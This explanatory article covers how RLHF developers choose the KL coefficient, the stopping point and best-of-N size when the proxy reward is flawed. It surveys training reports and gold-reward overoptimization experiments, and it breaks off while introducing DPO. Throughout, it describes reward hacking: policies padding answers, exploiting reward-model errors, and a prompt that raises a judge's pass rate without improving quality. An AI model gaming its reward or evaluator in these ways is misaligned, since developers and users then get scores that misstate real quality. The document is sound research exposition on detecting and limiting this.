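# Choosing how strongly to restrain optimization when the true objective cannot be measured

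## The three controls and why their settings are hard to choose

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. People compare pairs of answers, developers train a second model (the reward model) to predict which answer people will prefer, and an optimizer adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher. This score, the proxy reward, stands in for the true objective, which is whatever the developers want from the system, such as correct, useful and safe answers. They can measure the true objective only rarely, at great expense, or not at all. Lambert (2026) says in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that this substitution is ordinary practice in preference training, and that even a reward model trained about as well as current tools allow is at best correlated with how the system performs in use.

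Answer length is a common example. Suppose raters tend to pick the longer of two correct answers because it looks more thorough. A reward model trained on their choices will give longer answers higher scores. At first this does no harm, because terse answers become fuller, but with enough optimization the language model starts to pad its answers. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal et al., 2023) found that most of the reward gained in RLHF came from longer answers, and that a reward based only on length reproduced most of the downstream improvement.

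That finding is now out of date in one respect. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports the classic preference for verbose answers in an older reward model, but several newer ones, trained on data curated to remove that preference, penalize verbosity and can rank a short wrong answer above a correct one. Fixing one flaw at a time is also not enough. According to *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), reward models typically rely on several correlated features that each carry some signal about quality, so a fix for length alone redirects the optimization towards another of them. Developers therefore optimize against a score they know is faulty and limit how strongly they do so.

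### The KL penalty

The usual way to hold it back is to keep the optimized model close to the model it started from, the reference policy. ("Policy" is the reinforcement-learning word for a rule that assigns probabilities to actions, which here are answers.) The reference is most often the model after instruction tuning, though an earlier checkpoint of the same training will also serve. The measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. With π for the optimized model, π₀ for the reference, x for a prompt and y for an answer drawn from π, it is

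KL(π ‖ π₀) = E[ ln π(y|x) − ln π₀(y|x) ]

The value is measured in nats because the logarithm is natural. It is zero when the two models give every answer the same probability, and large when π often produces answers that π₀ would hardly ever produce. Estimating it takes little computation. We sample answers from π, subtract each answer's log-probability under π₀ from its log-probability under π, and average the differences.

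Training then maximizes the proxy reward r minus a charge for distance:

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

The weight β is the KL coefficient. Lambert describes this penalty as the most popular form of regularization, found in most RLHF implementations as of 2026. The objective has an exact solution, which Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, write as

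π*(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) · exp( r(x, y) / β )

If two answers are equally likely under the reference and one scores a point higher, the optimal policy with β = 10 makes the higher-scoring answer about 1.1 times as likely as the other. With β = 1 the ratio is 2.7, and with β = 0.1 it is about 22,000. A large β keeps the policy close to the reference, while a small β concentrates its output on the highest-scoring answers, whether or not they are actually better.

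The solution depends on r and β only through the ratio r/β, so if a developer doubles every score, the same β restrains the model half as much. A β taken from another training run is therefore of little use unless the two reward models score on the same scale.

A developer can also set a ceiling on the KL divergence and maximize the reward without exceeding it. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) describes both versions. The solution has the same exponential form, with the weight chosen so that the divergence exactly meets the ceiling. A ceiling may be easier to picture than a coefficient, but the developer will find it no easier to justify a particular value.

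### Early stopping and best-of-N

Early stopping limits optimization through the length of training. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, observed that the KL divergence from the starting model grows steadily during reinforcement learning, so when training stops determines how far the model has moved. In their experiments, where a large reward model stood in for the true objective, the KL penalty had an effect "akin to early stopping", in that quality depended on the divergence reached and not on the penalty's coefficient. They caution that this result may be sensitive to other training settings.

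Best-of-N sampling draws N answers to each prompt from the reference policy, scores them with the proxy reward, and returns the highest-scoring one. It doesn't change the model's weights, and its only control is N. At N = 1, the output is an ordinary sample from the reference policy. Increasing N selects more strongly for the proxy reward.

The divergence that best-of-N produces follows from a short calculation. Give each answer the number u, the share of the reference policy's answers that score below it. For a single random draw u is uniform between 0 and 1, and for the highest of N draws it has density N·u^(N−1). Hence

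KL = ∫₀¹ N·u^(N−1) · ln( N·u^(N−1) ) du = ln N − (N−1)/N

This gives about 0.64 nats for N = 4, 1.84 for N = 16, 3.17 for N = 64 and 5.91 for N = 1,000. The divergence grows logarithmically, so going from 64 samples to 1,000 takes nearly sixteen times the computation but does not quite double the divergence.

Beirami and colleagues showed that the formula, which papers had quoted for years as an equality, is in general only an upper bound. In their counterexample, the reference policy has two equally likely answers, one of which scores higher. Best-of-N returns the higher-scoring answer with probability 1 − 1/2^N, and the true divergence never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit. Mroueh shows that equality holds when no two answers share a score and the scores have a continuous, strictly increasing distribution. Real text is discrete, but the error is small as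 long as N² times the probability of the most likely single answer stays far below 1. This is safe to assume for paragraphs of prose but not for yes-or-no questions.

Best-of-N also guarantees that no kind of outcome becomes more than N times as likely as it was under the reference policy, however wrongly the reward model scores it. The KL penalty gives no such guarantee. If one answer from the reference policy is of a given kind with probability p, then at least one of N draws is of that kind with probability 1 − (1−p)^N, which is at most N·p. Best-of-N can return such an answer only if one of the draws produced it, so the probability that it does is also at most N·p. The density above gives the same bound, since N·u^(N−1) is never larger than N.

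The guarantee is more useful for rarer failures. A behaviour that the reference policy shows once in a million answers will turn up at most 64 times in a million under best-of-64. But if one in fifty of the policy's answers is padded, and the reward model ranks padded answers above all others, best-of-64 returns a padded answer about 73 percent of the time.

A trained policy has no such cap. At the same 3.17 nats, it can raise the one-in-a-million behaviour to a probability of about 27 percent if it leaves the relative odds of all other answers unchanged. Equal KL divergence therefore doesn't imply equal risk. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-N for a comparable effect, and they advise against using KL to compare amounts of optimization across methods. Within a single method, KL is still a usable measure of distance from the reference policy,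 and a higher β, an earlier stop and a smaller N all reduce that distance.

### The rise and fall of the true objective

As a developer loosens any of the three controls, the proxy reward rises. The true objective often rises with it at first, then peaks and declines while the proxy reward keeps rising. The stage after the peak is called overoptimization.

| Optimization against the proxy | Proxy reward | True objective | Answers, in the length example |
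|---|---|---|---|
| None (N = 1, no training steps, or a very large β) | Starting level | Starting level | Often too terse |
| Light | Higher | Higher | Fuller explanations |
| At the peak | Higher still | Highest | Complete, little padding |
| Past the peak | Still rising | Falling | Repetition and filler |
| Far past the peak | Highest | Possibly below the starting level | Mostly filler |

Lambert distinguishes overoptimization from overfitting. An overfitted model scores well on its training examples but badly on new ones by the same measure, whereas an overoptimized model earns more proxy reward on new prompts too. Holding some prompts out of training, the standard safeguard against overfitting, therefore can't detect overoptimization if the same reward model does the scoring.

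Not every faulty proxy produces this curve. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun et al., 2025), which calls the peak the "hacking threshold", distinguishes four cases: the true objective may improve throughout, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or decline from the first step. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) gives an example of a harmless error. A proxy that overrates every answer by the same amount still ranks them correctly, so selecting by it does no damage. The paper also reports a production case in which the score rose but quality did not. A revised prompt raised a judge model's pass rate for the system's stated reasons from 23.1 to 80.0 percent by adopting the judge's favoured vocabulary, but the system's precision at identifying defects did not change.

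Researchers disagree somewhat about how many times the curve can turn. Khalaf and colleagues argue that for best-of-N it turns at most once. In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) prove a looser limit, that the best-of-N curve has no more turns than a plot of average true quality against the rank of the proxy score. If that plot has a single peak, a developer can safely stop at the first decline in the curve, but if it rises and falls repeatedly, the first decline could be a local dip.

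### Why the proxy cannot settle the matter

The right strength of conservatism puts the system at the peak of the true objective, where further gains in proxy reward stop improving it. Finding that peak requires knowing where the proxy fails, but the proxy reward does not indicate this because it keeps rising through the peak and beyond.

No rule that uses only reward model scores, KL divergences and training curves can always choose the best β. The same language model and reward model could serve two groups of users, one that values long answers as much as the reward model's scores imply and another that finds them tiresome after the second paragraph. All the scores, KL divergences and training curves would be identical for both groups, but the best β would be much smaller for the first. The rule would have to return the same β for both, so it would be wrong for at least one.

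The theory of best-of-N has the same problem. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) proves that the method is optimal, measured by how often its answers win comparisons, when N is optimally tuned. Without that tuning, performance can rise and then fall as N grows. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, explain why N is hard to tune. A larger N makes it likelier that the candidates include a good answer, but also likelier that one of them exploits an error in the reward model. The N that balances the two depends on the size of that error, which is unknown. They concede that it may be impossible to know the N at which overoptimization begins, especially for each individual prompt. Khalaf and colleagues offer an algorithm, HedgeTune, that computes the N at which performance peaks, but it requires a set of answers scored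 by the true reward, which they name as a main limitation.

Even being able to measure true quality at some values of N may not be enough to choose N well. Gui and colleagues consider a reward model whose errors lie entirely within the top slice of its scores. If that slice is the top thousandth, the errors can change average true quality at N = 16 by at most 1.6 percent of the quality scale's full range, and their effect becomes fully visible only when N approaches 1,000. A developer who has measured true quality at every N up to 16, and seen it rise each time, has learned almost nothing about quality at N = 1,000. Gui and colleagues advise never extrapolating a rising curve beyond the number of samples tested.

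Developers still have to pick a setting, and they could draw on four sources of information: the proxy itself, an evaluation signal, a warning sign that needs no labels, and an assumption about how wrong the proxy is.

The proxy's scores are already available, and they show how much reward each additional nat adds. It is sensible to stop when the gains become small, but a slowdown in the proxy score and a fall in the true objective can each happen without the other.

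An evaluation signal is any measurement used to judge the finished system, such as a benchmark, a judge model or human ratings. It is the closest available substitute for the true objective. Wahi treats true reward as an idealization that tests and expert reviews approximate, and asks researchers to state what their evaluation measures. An evaluation signal can err in the same direction as the proxy. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) compared reward models and language-model judges with human preferences and found that both diverge from them on length and vagueness. If a judge and a reward model both overrate long answers, the judge's scores will peak later than true reward does. A measurement that has helped to choose a setting is also no longer an independent check on the result.

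A label-free warning sign is a quantity that tends to change when the proxy becomes unreliable and that can be measured without anyone labeling answers. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) trains a predictor to reproduce the reward model's internal features on typical answers. When the prediction is poor, the answer is probably atypical, so the method subtracts a penalty from its score before choosing among the N candidates. The method assumes that the reward model's errors occur on unfamiliar answers, but a padded answer may be entirely familiar and so receive little penalty.

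An assumption about the proxy's error can take the place of measurement, but the conclusion can depend heavily on that assumption. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024), by Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, shows that if the reward model's errors are light-tailed, meaning that very large errors are extremely rare, loosening the KL penalty lets the optimal policy reach arbitrarily high true utility. If the errors are heavy-tailed, some policies earn arbitrarily high proxy reward but are no more useful than the reference policy.

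## What training reports say about how the settings were chosen

Developers who publish their settings have mostly either chosen them using an evaluation signal, such as human ratings or benchmark scores, or reused values from earlier runs. None of the reports discussed here derived a setting from a theory of how the proxy fails. This section starts with OpenAI's papers from 2019 to 2022, which together cover all three controls and usually state how each was set.

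### A target for the KL divergence

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues trained GPT-2 on four tasks: continuing a story cheerfully, continuing a story with vivid description, summarizing news articles, and summarizing Reddit posts. They rescaled the reward model so that its scores had mean 0 and variance 1 on the reference policy's text. On that scale, β = 0.1 subtracts one standard deviation of reward for every 10 nats of KL divergence from the reference policy.

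Runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different divergences, which made them hard to compare. For some experiments the team therefore adjusted β during training to hold the divergence near a chosen target:

e = clip( (KL − target) / target, −0.2, 0.2 )

new β = old β · (1 + 0.1 · e)

The clip function replaces any value outside the stated limits with the nearest limit. With a target of 10 nats and a current divergence of 11, e is 0.1 and β rises by 1 percent. At 12 nats or more, β rises by 2 percent, the most the rule allows, so doubling β takes at least 35 updates. When the divergence is below the target, β falls in the same way.

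This rule does not measure quality. The developer chooses a target divergence instead of β, and the target is no easier to justify than a ceiling on the divergence. Ziegler and colleagues set the target at 6 nats for descriptive text and 10 for cheerful text. For summaries, they fixed β at 0.1 for news and 0.03 for Reddit. Their sections on method and experiments give no reason for any of these four numbers. In a trial with a sentiment classifier as the known reward, larger divergences brought more reward but less natural text, so the reward could not be used to decide where to stop.

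In the story tasks, labelers judged only the style of a continuation, and the team also relied on the KL penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic. The reward model therefore omitted part of the true objective, and the choice of KL target determined how much that part counted.

The controller can also disrupt training. *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment* (2023) describes a run with adaptive control and a starting β of 0.05. The policy moved far from the reference, the penalty grew until it dominated the reward, and the reward began to fall midway through training. Without KL control, the same algorithm reached a higher reward but diverged much further from the reference.

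Asking the labelers which setting they liked best would not have improved the summaries. They preferred the trained model's output to human-written reference summaries for 96 percent of Reddit posts and 84 percent of news articles, although the model copied whole sentences 71 and 98 percent of the time, respectively. Ziegler and colleagues interpreted this as a mismatch between the quality they wanted and the quality the labelers had judged, and suspected that labelers used copying as a quick check for accuracy. The same pool of labelers had supplied the reward model's training data, so their ratings would probably have favoured copying at any β.

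### Human ratings and computing budgets

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2022) used human ratings to choose β for InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions. They tried KL coefficients (β) from 0 to 2 and had people score the answers on a seven-point scale. Both ends of the range scored badly, values around 0.01 and 0.02 scored best, and the final models used 0.02. They also compared learning rates by human ratings and kept the checkpoints (saved copies of the model) that scored highest. For the smallest model, they found no benefit in training beyond 256,000 episodes, and when they doubled that number, its scores on two reading-comprehension benchmarks fell slightly below GPT-3's.

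This is the most direct evidence in any of these reports that the best β lies between extremes, but it is specific to one reward model's scale. OpenAI also changed the standard of judgement, asking labelers to put helpfulness first when they compared answers for the training data but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations.

A year earlier, *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) had used all three controls on GPT-3 models that answered questions with a text-based web browser. The reference policy imitated human demonstrations. The paper set β to 0.02 for reinforcement learning and reports that early stopping partly replaced tuning β. This penalty was weak relative to the reward model's scale, on which people would prefer an answer scoring one point higher 73 percent of the time. At 12 nats, the penalty was only 0.24 points, equivalent to a preference of 56 percent.

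The team used human evaluations to compare a couple of KL budgets for its largest model, which had 175 billion parameters, and stopped training it at about 12 nats. It drew on those evaluations to choose budgets for the 13-billion and 760-million-parameter models, which it stopped at 6.8 and 10.5 nats respectively. It used human evaluations sparingly because they were noisy and expensive, and it put less effort into tuning the smaller models.

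Nakano and colleagues chose the number of samples, N, to make efficient use of computation. With the same computation per answer, a developer can run a large model a few times or a small model many times. They looked for the combinations that gave the best answers for each amount of computation, and settled on N = 4 for the smallest model, 16 for the middle one and 64 for the largest. To score the combinations, they used a validation reward model, trained on separate data from the reward model that selected the answers. It predicted human preference well up to N = 64 when no reinforcement learning was used. They expected it to overrate the answers at a large enough N, because selection would eventually exploit its errors as well. Their N = 64 is therefore an efficient setting within the range where the proxy was still reliable, and not an estimate of the N at which answer quality peaks.

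The results also support the warning against comparing methods by their divergence. People preferred the largest model's best-of-64 answers to those of the reference policy 68 percent of the time, and the reinforcement-learning model's answers 58 percent of the time. Yet best-of-64 diverges from the reference policy by at most 3.17 nats, about a quarter of the reinforcement-learning model's divergence.

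### A sweep with a second reward model as judge

Academic groups can seldom afford human ratings at every setting. Mukobi, Chatain and colleagues (2023), in *SuperHF*, judged their settings with a held-out reward model. They had split their preference data in half, trained one reward model on each half, optimized against the first and reported scores from the second. While tuning ordinary RLHF on LLaMA-7B, an open model, they tried ten values of β and kept everything else fixed:

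| β | 0 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.3 | 0.35 | 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | −2.86 | −2.84 | −2.84 | −2.77 | −2.24 | −1.85 | −2.07 | −2.21 | −2.18 | −2.13 |

Mukobi and colleagues attribute the low scores below 0.2 to unstable training, which failed before the optimizer could exploit anything, although the peak at 0.2 resembles the rise and fall of a true objective. In their wider search over settings, 37 percent of the RLHF runs diverged and only 15 percent raised the reward.

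The setup of the sweep also favored 0.2. That was the initial coefficient in the published recipe the team began from, and the other settings in the sweep came from its best run, which used 0.2. Each average is based on 400 answers. If individual scores vary as much as they do elsewhere in the paper, with a standard deviation of about 1.8, the standard error is roughly 0.09, not counting variation between random seeds. The gap between 0.2 and 0.25 is therefore barely distinguishable from noise.

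A second reward model can also miss the failure that β is supposed to prevent. SuperHF, the method developed by Mukobi and colleagues, fine-tunes the model on its highest-scoring samples and adds a KL penalty weighted by β. With β at zero, the model earned the highest held-out scores, but its answers became nearly identical. When asked how an ice cream machine dispenses ice cream, it replied that the conversation violated community standards. The two reward models tended to give the same answer similar scores, so scores from the second did not reveal errors that both shared. The team noticed the collapse by measuring how similar the answers were to one another. With β at 0.35, answers stayed almost as varied as the original model's, and the reward was only slightly lower.

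### Tülu 3 and benchmark scores

Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) give a much fuller record in *Tülu 3*. They built their models on Meta's Llama 3.1 in three stages: fine-tuning on example answers, training on preference pairs, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In the last stage, a program replaces the reward model and gives 10 points for a correct answer and none for a wrong one. The usual KL penalty still applies.

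At β = 0.05, those 10 points offset the penalty for 200 nats of divergence, so the optimal policy is almost exactly the reference policy restricted to its correct answers. If the reference policy solves a problem with probability p, the restricted policy diverges from it by −ln p nats on that problem. That is 0.69 nats for a problem the reference solves half the time and 2.3 nats for one it solves a tenth of the time. Any further divergence adds nothing to correctness. This agrees with the team's results on two mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K (school word problems) and MATH (competition problems), where allowing more divergence did not necessarily raise the reward.

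Lambert and colleagues tried β = 0.1, 0.05, 0.03 and 0.01 on GSM8K, MATH and IFEval, a test of instructions with checkable constraints. They also tried values as low as 0.001 on GSM8K and as high as 0.15 in the final runs of the 8-billion-parameter model. With a lower β, the models diverged further from the starting model and their average score over all benchmarks usually fell, which the team calls overoptimization. In one set of runs, however, the run that diverged most had the highest average score. A program that checks arithmetic is rarely wrong about arithmetic, but it covers only a small part of what the developers want from a general assistant.

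The final 8-billion-parameter model used β = 0.05. The report is inconsistent about the 70-billion-parameter model. Its list of settings gives 0.07, but its text gives 0.7 and refers to earlier development runs. The difference may not have mattered much, since the divergence stayed well below 1 nat throughout the run, probably because the learning rate was low. In early trials with a higher rate, the divergence could rise sharply and the average scores could fall.

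The team also used benchmark scores to decide when to stop training. It tested the 8-billion-parameter model every 100 steps and the 70-billion-parameter model every 40, and in both cases released a checkpoint from before the end of the run. For the smaller model, it chose the checkpoint with the best overall results on MATH and IFEval. Some other runs reached 89.4 percent on GSM8K and 84.8 on IFEval, compared with 87.6 and 82.4 for the released model, but tended to do worse on other benchmarks. The released model's average over all benchmarks rose only from 64.4 to 64.8 in this stage, and its safety score fell from 87.2 to 85.5.

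Scores used to choose settings can overstate how well the resulting model performs, so Lambert and colleagues divided their evaluations into two sets. They used the development set, which included GSM8K, MATH, IFEval and the safety tests, to choose data, algorithms and settings. The unseen set tested most of the same skills in other ways, for example with DeepMind Mathematics and a new collection of instruction constraints. They did not look at its scores while developing the models, so they could use it afterwards to see how far their choices had overfitted the development set. The unseen set had no safety tests, so it provides no held-out check on safety.

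### Training without the KL penalty

In 2025 several developers of reasoning models dropped the penalty. *DAPO* (Yu, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) trained the open model Qwen2.5-32B on competition mathematics. It started from group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the algorithm that DeepSeek used for its reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. GRPO samples several answers to each question, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

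Standard GRPO has a KL penalty, but Lambert points out that it adds the penalty to the training loss, whereas standard RLHF subtracts it from the reward. This changes what β, the penalty's coefficient, means. Doubling every reward would change the strength of the restraint in standard RLHF but not in GRPO, which divides by the rewards' standard deviation and so cancels their scale.

Yu and colleagues removed the penalty, arguing that a model learning to reason at length can move far from its starting point, so the restriction is unnecessary. They also avoided a learned reward model, because such models are prone to reward hacking, and instead gave +1 for a correct final answer and −1 for anything else. Their argument against the penalty is reasonable for a model that began near zero on the AIME, a mathematics competition, and had much to learn. But they didn't test the effect of removing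 the penalty on its own. They list five changes to plain GRPO to explain how the score rose from 30 to 50 points, and removing the penalty is not among them.

Others also removed the penalty, with brief justifications. *UloRL* (2025), which describes a method for training on very long outputs, follows DAPO in removing it. *LORE* (2025), which describes a model that judges the relevance of search results, argues that fine-tuning has already fixed the model's way of reasoning and output format, so a penalty would only keep it from finding better reasoning. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI, calls removal "a common practice" and adds that it led to neither overoptimization nor unstable training.

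The same institute had reported overoptimization in Tülu 3 a year earlier. The two findings come from different models, algorithms and training tasks, so they don't contradict each other, but a developer can't take either as a general rule. A model trained without a penalty in the last stage may also have been restrained in an earlier one. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) notes that Olmo 3's reasoning model had first gone through direct preference optimization, which trains on preference pairs and has its own KL restraint against a reference policy.

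*Target Policy Optimization* (2026) is a counterexample. On tasks that give a reward only at the end, GRPO collapsed without a KL term, and its error rose as training went on. The paper set the KL coefficient β to 0.04 for this baseline. Its models learned from scratch and had no reference policy, so the penalty measured distance from the recent version of the model that had produced the training samples. The penalty kept training stable but did not preserve earlier behaviour.

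### Clipping, training length and the last checkpoint

Without a KL penalty, clipping is the main limit on each update. The optimizer divides the probability of each token (a word or piece of a word) under the new model by its probability under the model that produced the samples. Once this ratio leaves a set range, usually 0.8 to 1.2, the objective stops rewarding further movement in that direction. Yu and colleagues raised the upper limit to 1.28 because the usual one mainly restricts rare tokens. Under the usual limit, a token with probability 0.01 can rise only to 0.012 in one round, while one at 0.9 has no effective limit. Outputs stayed more varied with the higher limit.

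Clipping limits how far the model moves in each round but not how far it moves in total, because each round starts from the latest model. If a token's probability rose by the full 28 percent every round, it could go from 0.01 to 0.9 in 19 rounds, compared with 25 under the usual limit. The total movement depends on the learning rate and the number of steps, so much of the restraint that β used to provide now comes from the choice of checkpoint.

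Yu and colleagues monitored answer length, reward, validation accuracy, and entropy, which measures how varied the model's choices are. Very low entropy meant that the model had stopped exploring, and very high entropy often came with gibberish and repetition. They used length and validation accuracy together to judge whether a run was deteriorating. The final reward on the training problems often had little correlation with validation accuracy, so they could not have relied on reward to choose a checkpoint, even in a domain with exact answers. They do not state a rule for choosing it. They tracked accuracy on AIME 2024 during training, used it to compare design changes, and reported it as their main result.

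*Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* (2026) notes that most papers on verifiable rewards don't say how they selected checkpoints, and measures how the choice affects scores. Across 24 training runs, taking each benchmark's score from the checkpoint that did best on that benchmark raised scores by an average of 1.98 points for the baseline methods and 1.71 for the new ones, compared with stopping all runs at the same fixed budget. The gain was 0.52 points compared with reporting the single checkpoint that had the best overall score. Changing the selection rule also changed the ranking of several methods that were less than a point apart.

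A checkpoint can be chosen by applying a fixed rule to separate data. *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* (2026) compares an early checkpoint with the last of eight saved from a public GRPO run. The early one was the first to follow the required format more than 90 percent of the time on 300 validation problems, none of which were among the 135 used for the results. This rule picked step 25, although the model at step 50 solved more of the validation problems on a single try (18.1 percent against 14.2). The rule suited that comparison, but a developer looking for the best model would need a different criterion.

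### What the reports leave out

| Report | Setting | Range tried | What decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues | Targets of 6 and 10 nats; β = 0.1 and 0.03 | — | No reason given with the values |
| Nakano and colleagues | β = 0.02; stops at 6.8, 10.5 and about 12 nats; N = 4, 16 and 64 | A couple of KL budgets for the largest model; several N | Human ratings for the KL budget; validation reward model and computing cost for N |
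| Ouyang and colleagues | β = 0.02 | 0 to 2 | Human ratings |
| Mukobi and colleagues, RLHF baseline | β = 0.2 | Ten values from 0 to 0.4 | Held-out reward model |
| Lambert and colleagues, 8 billion parameters | β = 0.05; earlier checkpoint than the last | 0.001 to 0.15 | Development benchmarks |
| Lambert and colleagues, 70 billion parameters | β = 0.07 or 0.7; earlier checkpoint than the last | — | Earlier development runs |
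| Yu and colleagues | No KL penalty; clipping range 0.8 to 1.28 | — | Argument that the model can move far from its start |
| *Olmo 3* | No KL penalty | — | Common practice; no overoptimization seen |
| *LORE* | No KL penalty | — | Wish for freer exploration |
| *UloRL* | No KL penalty | — | Follows DAPO |

The best-documented choices are those where a team compared several values and reported who or what judged the results. When a report gives only a number, readers can't tell whether the team found it by a search, inherited it from older code or never varied it. WebGPT, for example, gives a β of 0.02 but explains its stopping points much better than this coefficient.

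Open checkpoints can make up for some of what a training report leaves out. The Allen Institute released Olmo 3 checkpoints from throughout training, so outsiders can measure how the model changed and test whether another stopping point would have been better. But they have to use their own evaluation signal, and they can't see the runs that the developers discarded.

OpenAI published its KL coefficients in 2021 and 2022, but Yu and colleagues complained in 2025 that it had concealed key technical details in its announcement of the reasoning model o1, and that DeepSeek had done the same in its report on R1, whose weights are public. When a developer withholds such details, outsiders can't establish whether it used a KL penalty, how many settings it compared, or whether it chose the checkpoint using the same benchmarks it announced. Lambert and colleagues could not rule out that closed models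 had been trained on the benchmarks used to compare them.

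## Experiments in which a gold reward stands in for the truth

Human ratings are too expensive to collect at every strength of optimization, so researchers who want to plot the whole curve replace human raters with a large reward model, whose scores serve as the gold reward. They train a smaller proxy model on labels from the gold model, optimize a policy against the proxy, and score the results with the gold model. They can then see where the gold score peaks, and we can ask what a developer would have needed to know to find that peak.

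### Two fitted laws

Gao and colleagues ran the experiment that most later work copies. Their gold model was the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the answer with the higher gold score as preferred. They kept a tenth of the comparisons for validation and trained proxies of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. The policy was usually a GPT-3 model with 1.2 billion parameters. They shifted the gold scores so that the starting policy averaged 0, and scaled them to a variance of 1.

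They then looked for formulas that describe the average gold score R. They wrote these in terms of d, the square root of the KL divergence from the reference policy, and found one for each method:

best-of-N: R = d · (a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: R = d · (a − b·ln d)

The constants a and b (α and β in the paper) take different values for each method and each proxy. Roughly, a sets how fast quality rises at first, and b sets how strongly the proxy's errors pull it down as the policy moves away. Gao and colleagues attribute the b term mostly to the proxy's failures on answers unlike its training data. The peak is where the slope is zero:

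best-of-N: a − 2b·d = 0, so d = a/2b and R = a²/4b

reinforcement learning: a − b·ln d − b = 0, so d = exp(a/b − 1) and R = b·exp(a/b − 1)

(One caption in the paper gives a/2b as the maximum gold score, but that is the distance at which the maximum occurs.)

The formulas also show how much a developer loses by missing the peak. If t is the distance reached divided by the peak distance, best-of-N keeps a share t(2 − t) of the peak gain, and reinforcement learning keeps t(1 − ln t). Both curves are flat near the peak, so a policy that goes 20 percent too far still keeps 96 percent of the gain under best-of-N and 98 percent under reinforcement learning. The gain falls to zero at twice the peak distance (four times the KL divergence) for best-of-N, and at about 2.7 times the peak distance (7.4 times the divergence) for reinforcement learning.

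The peak's location is harder to estimate for reinforcement learning than for best-of-N, because it depends exponentially on a/b. Increasing a/b by 10 percent, from 3 to 3.3, raises the peak's location from about 55 nats to about 100. The same change raises it by only 21 percent for best-of-N. Gao and colleagues also point out that the reinforcement-learning formula can't be right for very small d, where its slope becomes infinite.

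### How well the laws predict

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula after seeing results up to N = 1,000, or about 6 nats. They then ran the experiment up to N = 60,000, or about 10 nats, and the formula accurately predicted the new gold scores. Although N grew sixtyfold, d grew only from 2.4 to 3.2, so the extrapolation was smaller than it may appear. The reinforcement-learning formula had a weaker test, because they fitted it at low divergences and extrapolated to higher ones but had chosen its form after seeing all the data.

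They could not find a satisfactory formula for the proxy scores, so the curve that every developer can see was harder to predict than the gold curve. A straight line in d looked about right but fitted badly, and extrapolations came out too low.

The constants change smoothly with the size of the proxy. In the reinforcement-learning law, the constant a stays nearly the same and b falls as the proxy grows, so with larger proxies the gold score peaks higher and after more optimization. More training data also helps, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did hardly better than chance, whatever their size. Policy size mattered much less. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from optimization than a 1.2-billion-parameter one because it started from a higher score, but the gold score peaked at almost the same divergence for both. This evidence is only suggestive because it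 comes from just two policy sizes.

The formulas describe averages over many prompts, but individual prompts can behave differently, so no single number of samples suits every prompt. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", a 12-million-parameter proxy picked "A sponge" from 10 samples, which got a gold score of 0.48. With 100 samples it picked an answer about a tornado, which scored −0.34, and with 30,000 it picked an answer about potholes, which scored 0.55.

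The riddle also shows that a gold reward is only a stand-in, since this one scored the pothole above the sponge. Gao and colleagues name the gap between the labels and what people intend as their main limitation. They also warn that the results may not carry over to real settings, for instance because reward models resemble one another. When the proxy and the gold model share an error, as in Mukobi and colleagues' sweep, these experiments count it as quality.

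### What the KL penalty added

Gao and colleagues set the KL penalty to zero in most of their runs. They based their comparison of the penalty to early stopping on a separate test, in which they varied β and kept the policy and the proxy at 1.2 billion parameters each. At a given divergence, the penalty raised the policy's proxy reward but did not measurably raise its gold score, so the gap between the two widened. The penalty's only effect on the gold score was to make it settle earlier.

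If this holds generally, a developer only has to decide how much divergence to allow, because an unpenalized run passes through any divergence at which a penalized run would settle, with the same gold score. A penalty is still convenient because a run that has settled can continue without doing further harm, while a developer has to stop an unpenalized run at the right moment.

Gao and colleagues' caution about other training settings matters because they mostly used the defaults. Their optimizer, proximal policy optimization (PPO), restrains each update even without a KL penalty, by keeping the new policy close to a recent one. This slowed the drift from the reference policy and seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit KL penalty, for reasons they could not explain. A training method without that built-in restraint might benefit more from β. Gao and colleagues later said they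 chose KL divergence as their measure mostly because earlier work had used it.

### Later tests, including direct preference methods

Later experiments confirm the rise and fall in gold reward much better than they confirm the formulas. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, calls the pattern remarkably consistent across alignment methods and model sizes. The pattern also appears when the gold standard is an answer key, which can't share a reward model's biases. *best of n with misaligned reward models for math reasoning*, a post on the LessWrong forum, checked final answers to math problems and found that accuracy often rose and then fell as optimization increased.

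The most direct test of the formula comes from methods that train no separate reward model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) takes the exact solution of the KL-penalized objective and reads it backwards. If a policy is optimal for some reward, then that reward must be

r(x, y) = β · ln( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ) + a term that is the same for every answer to x

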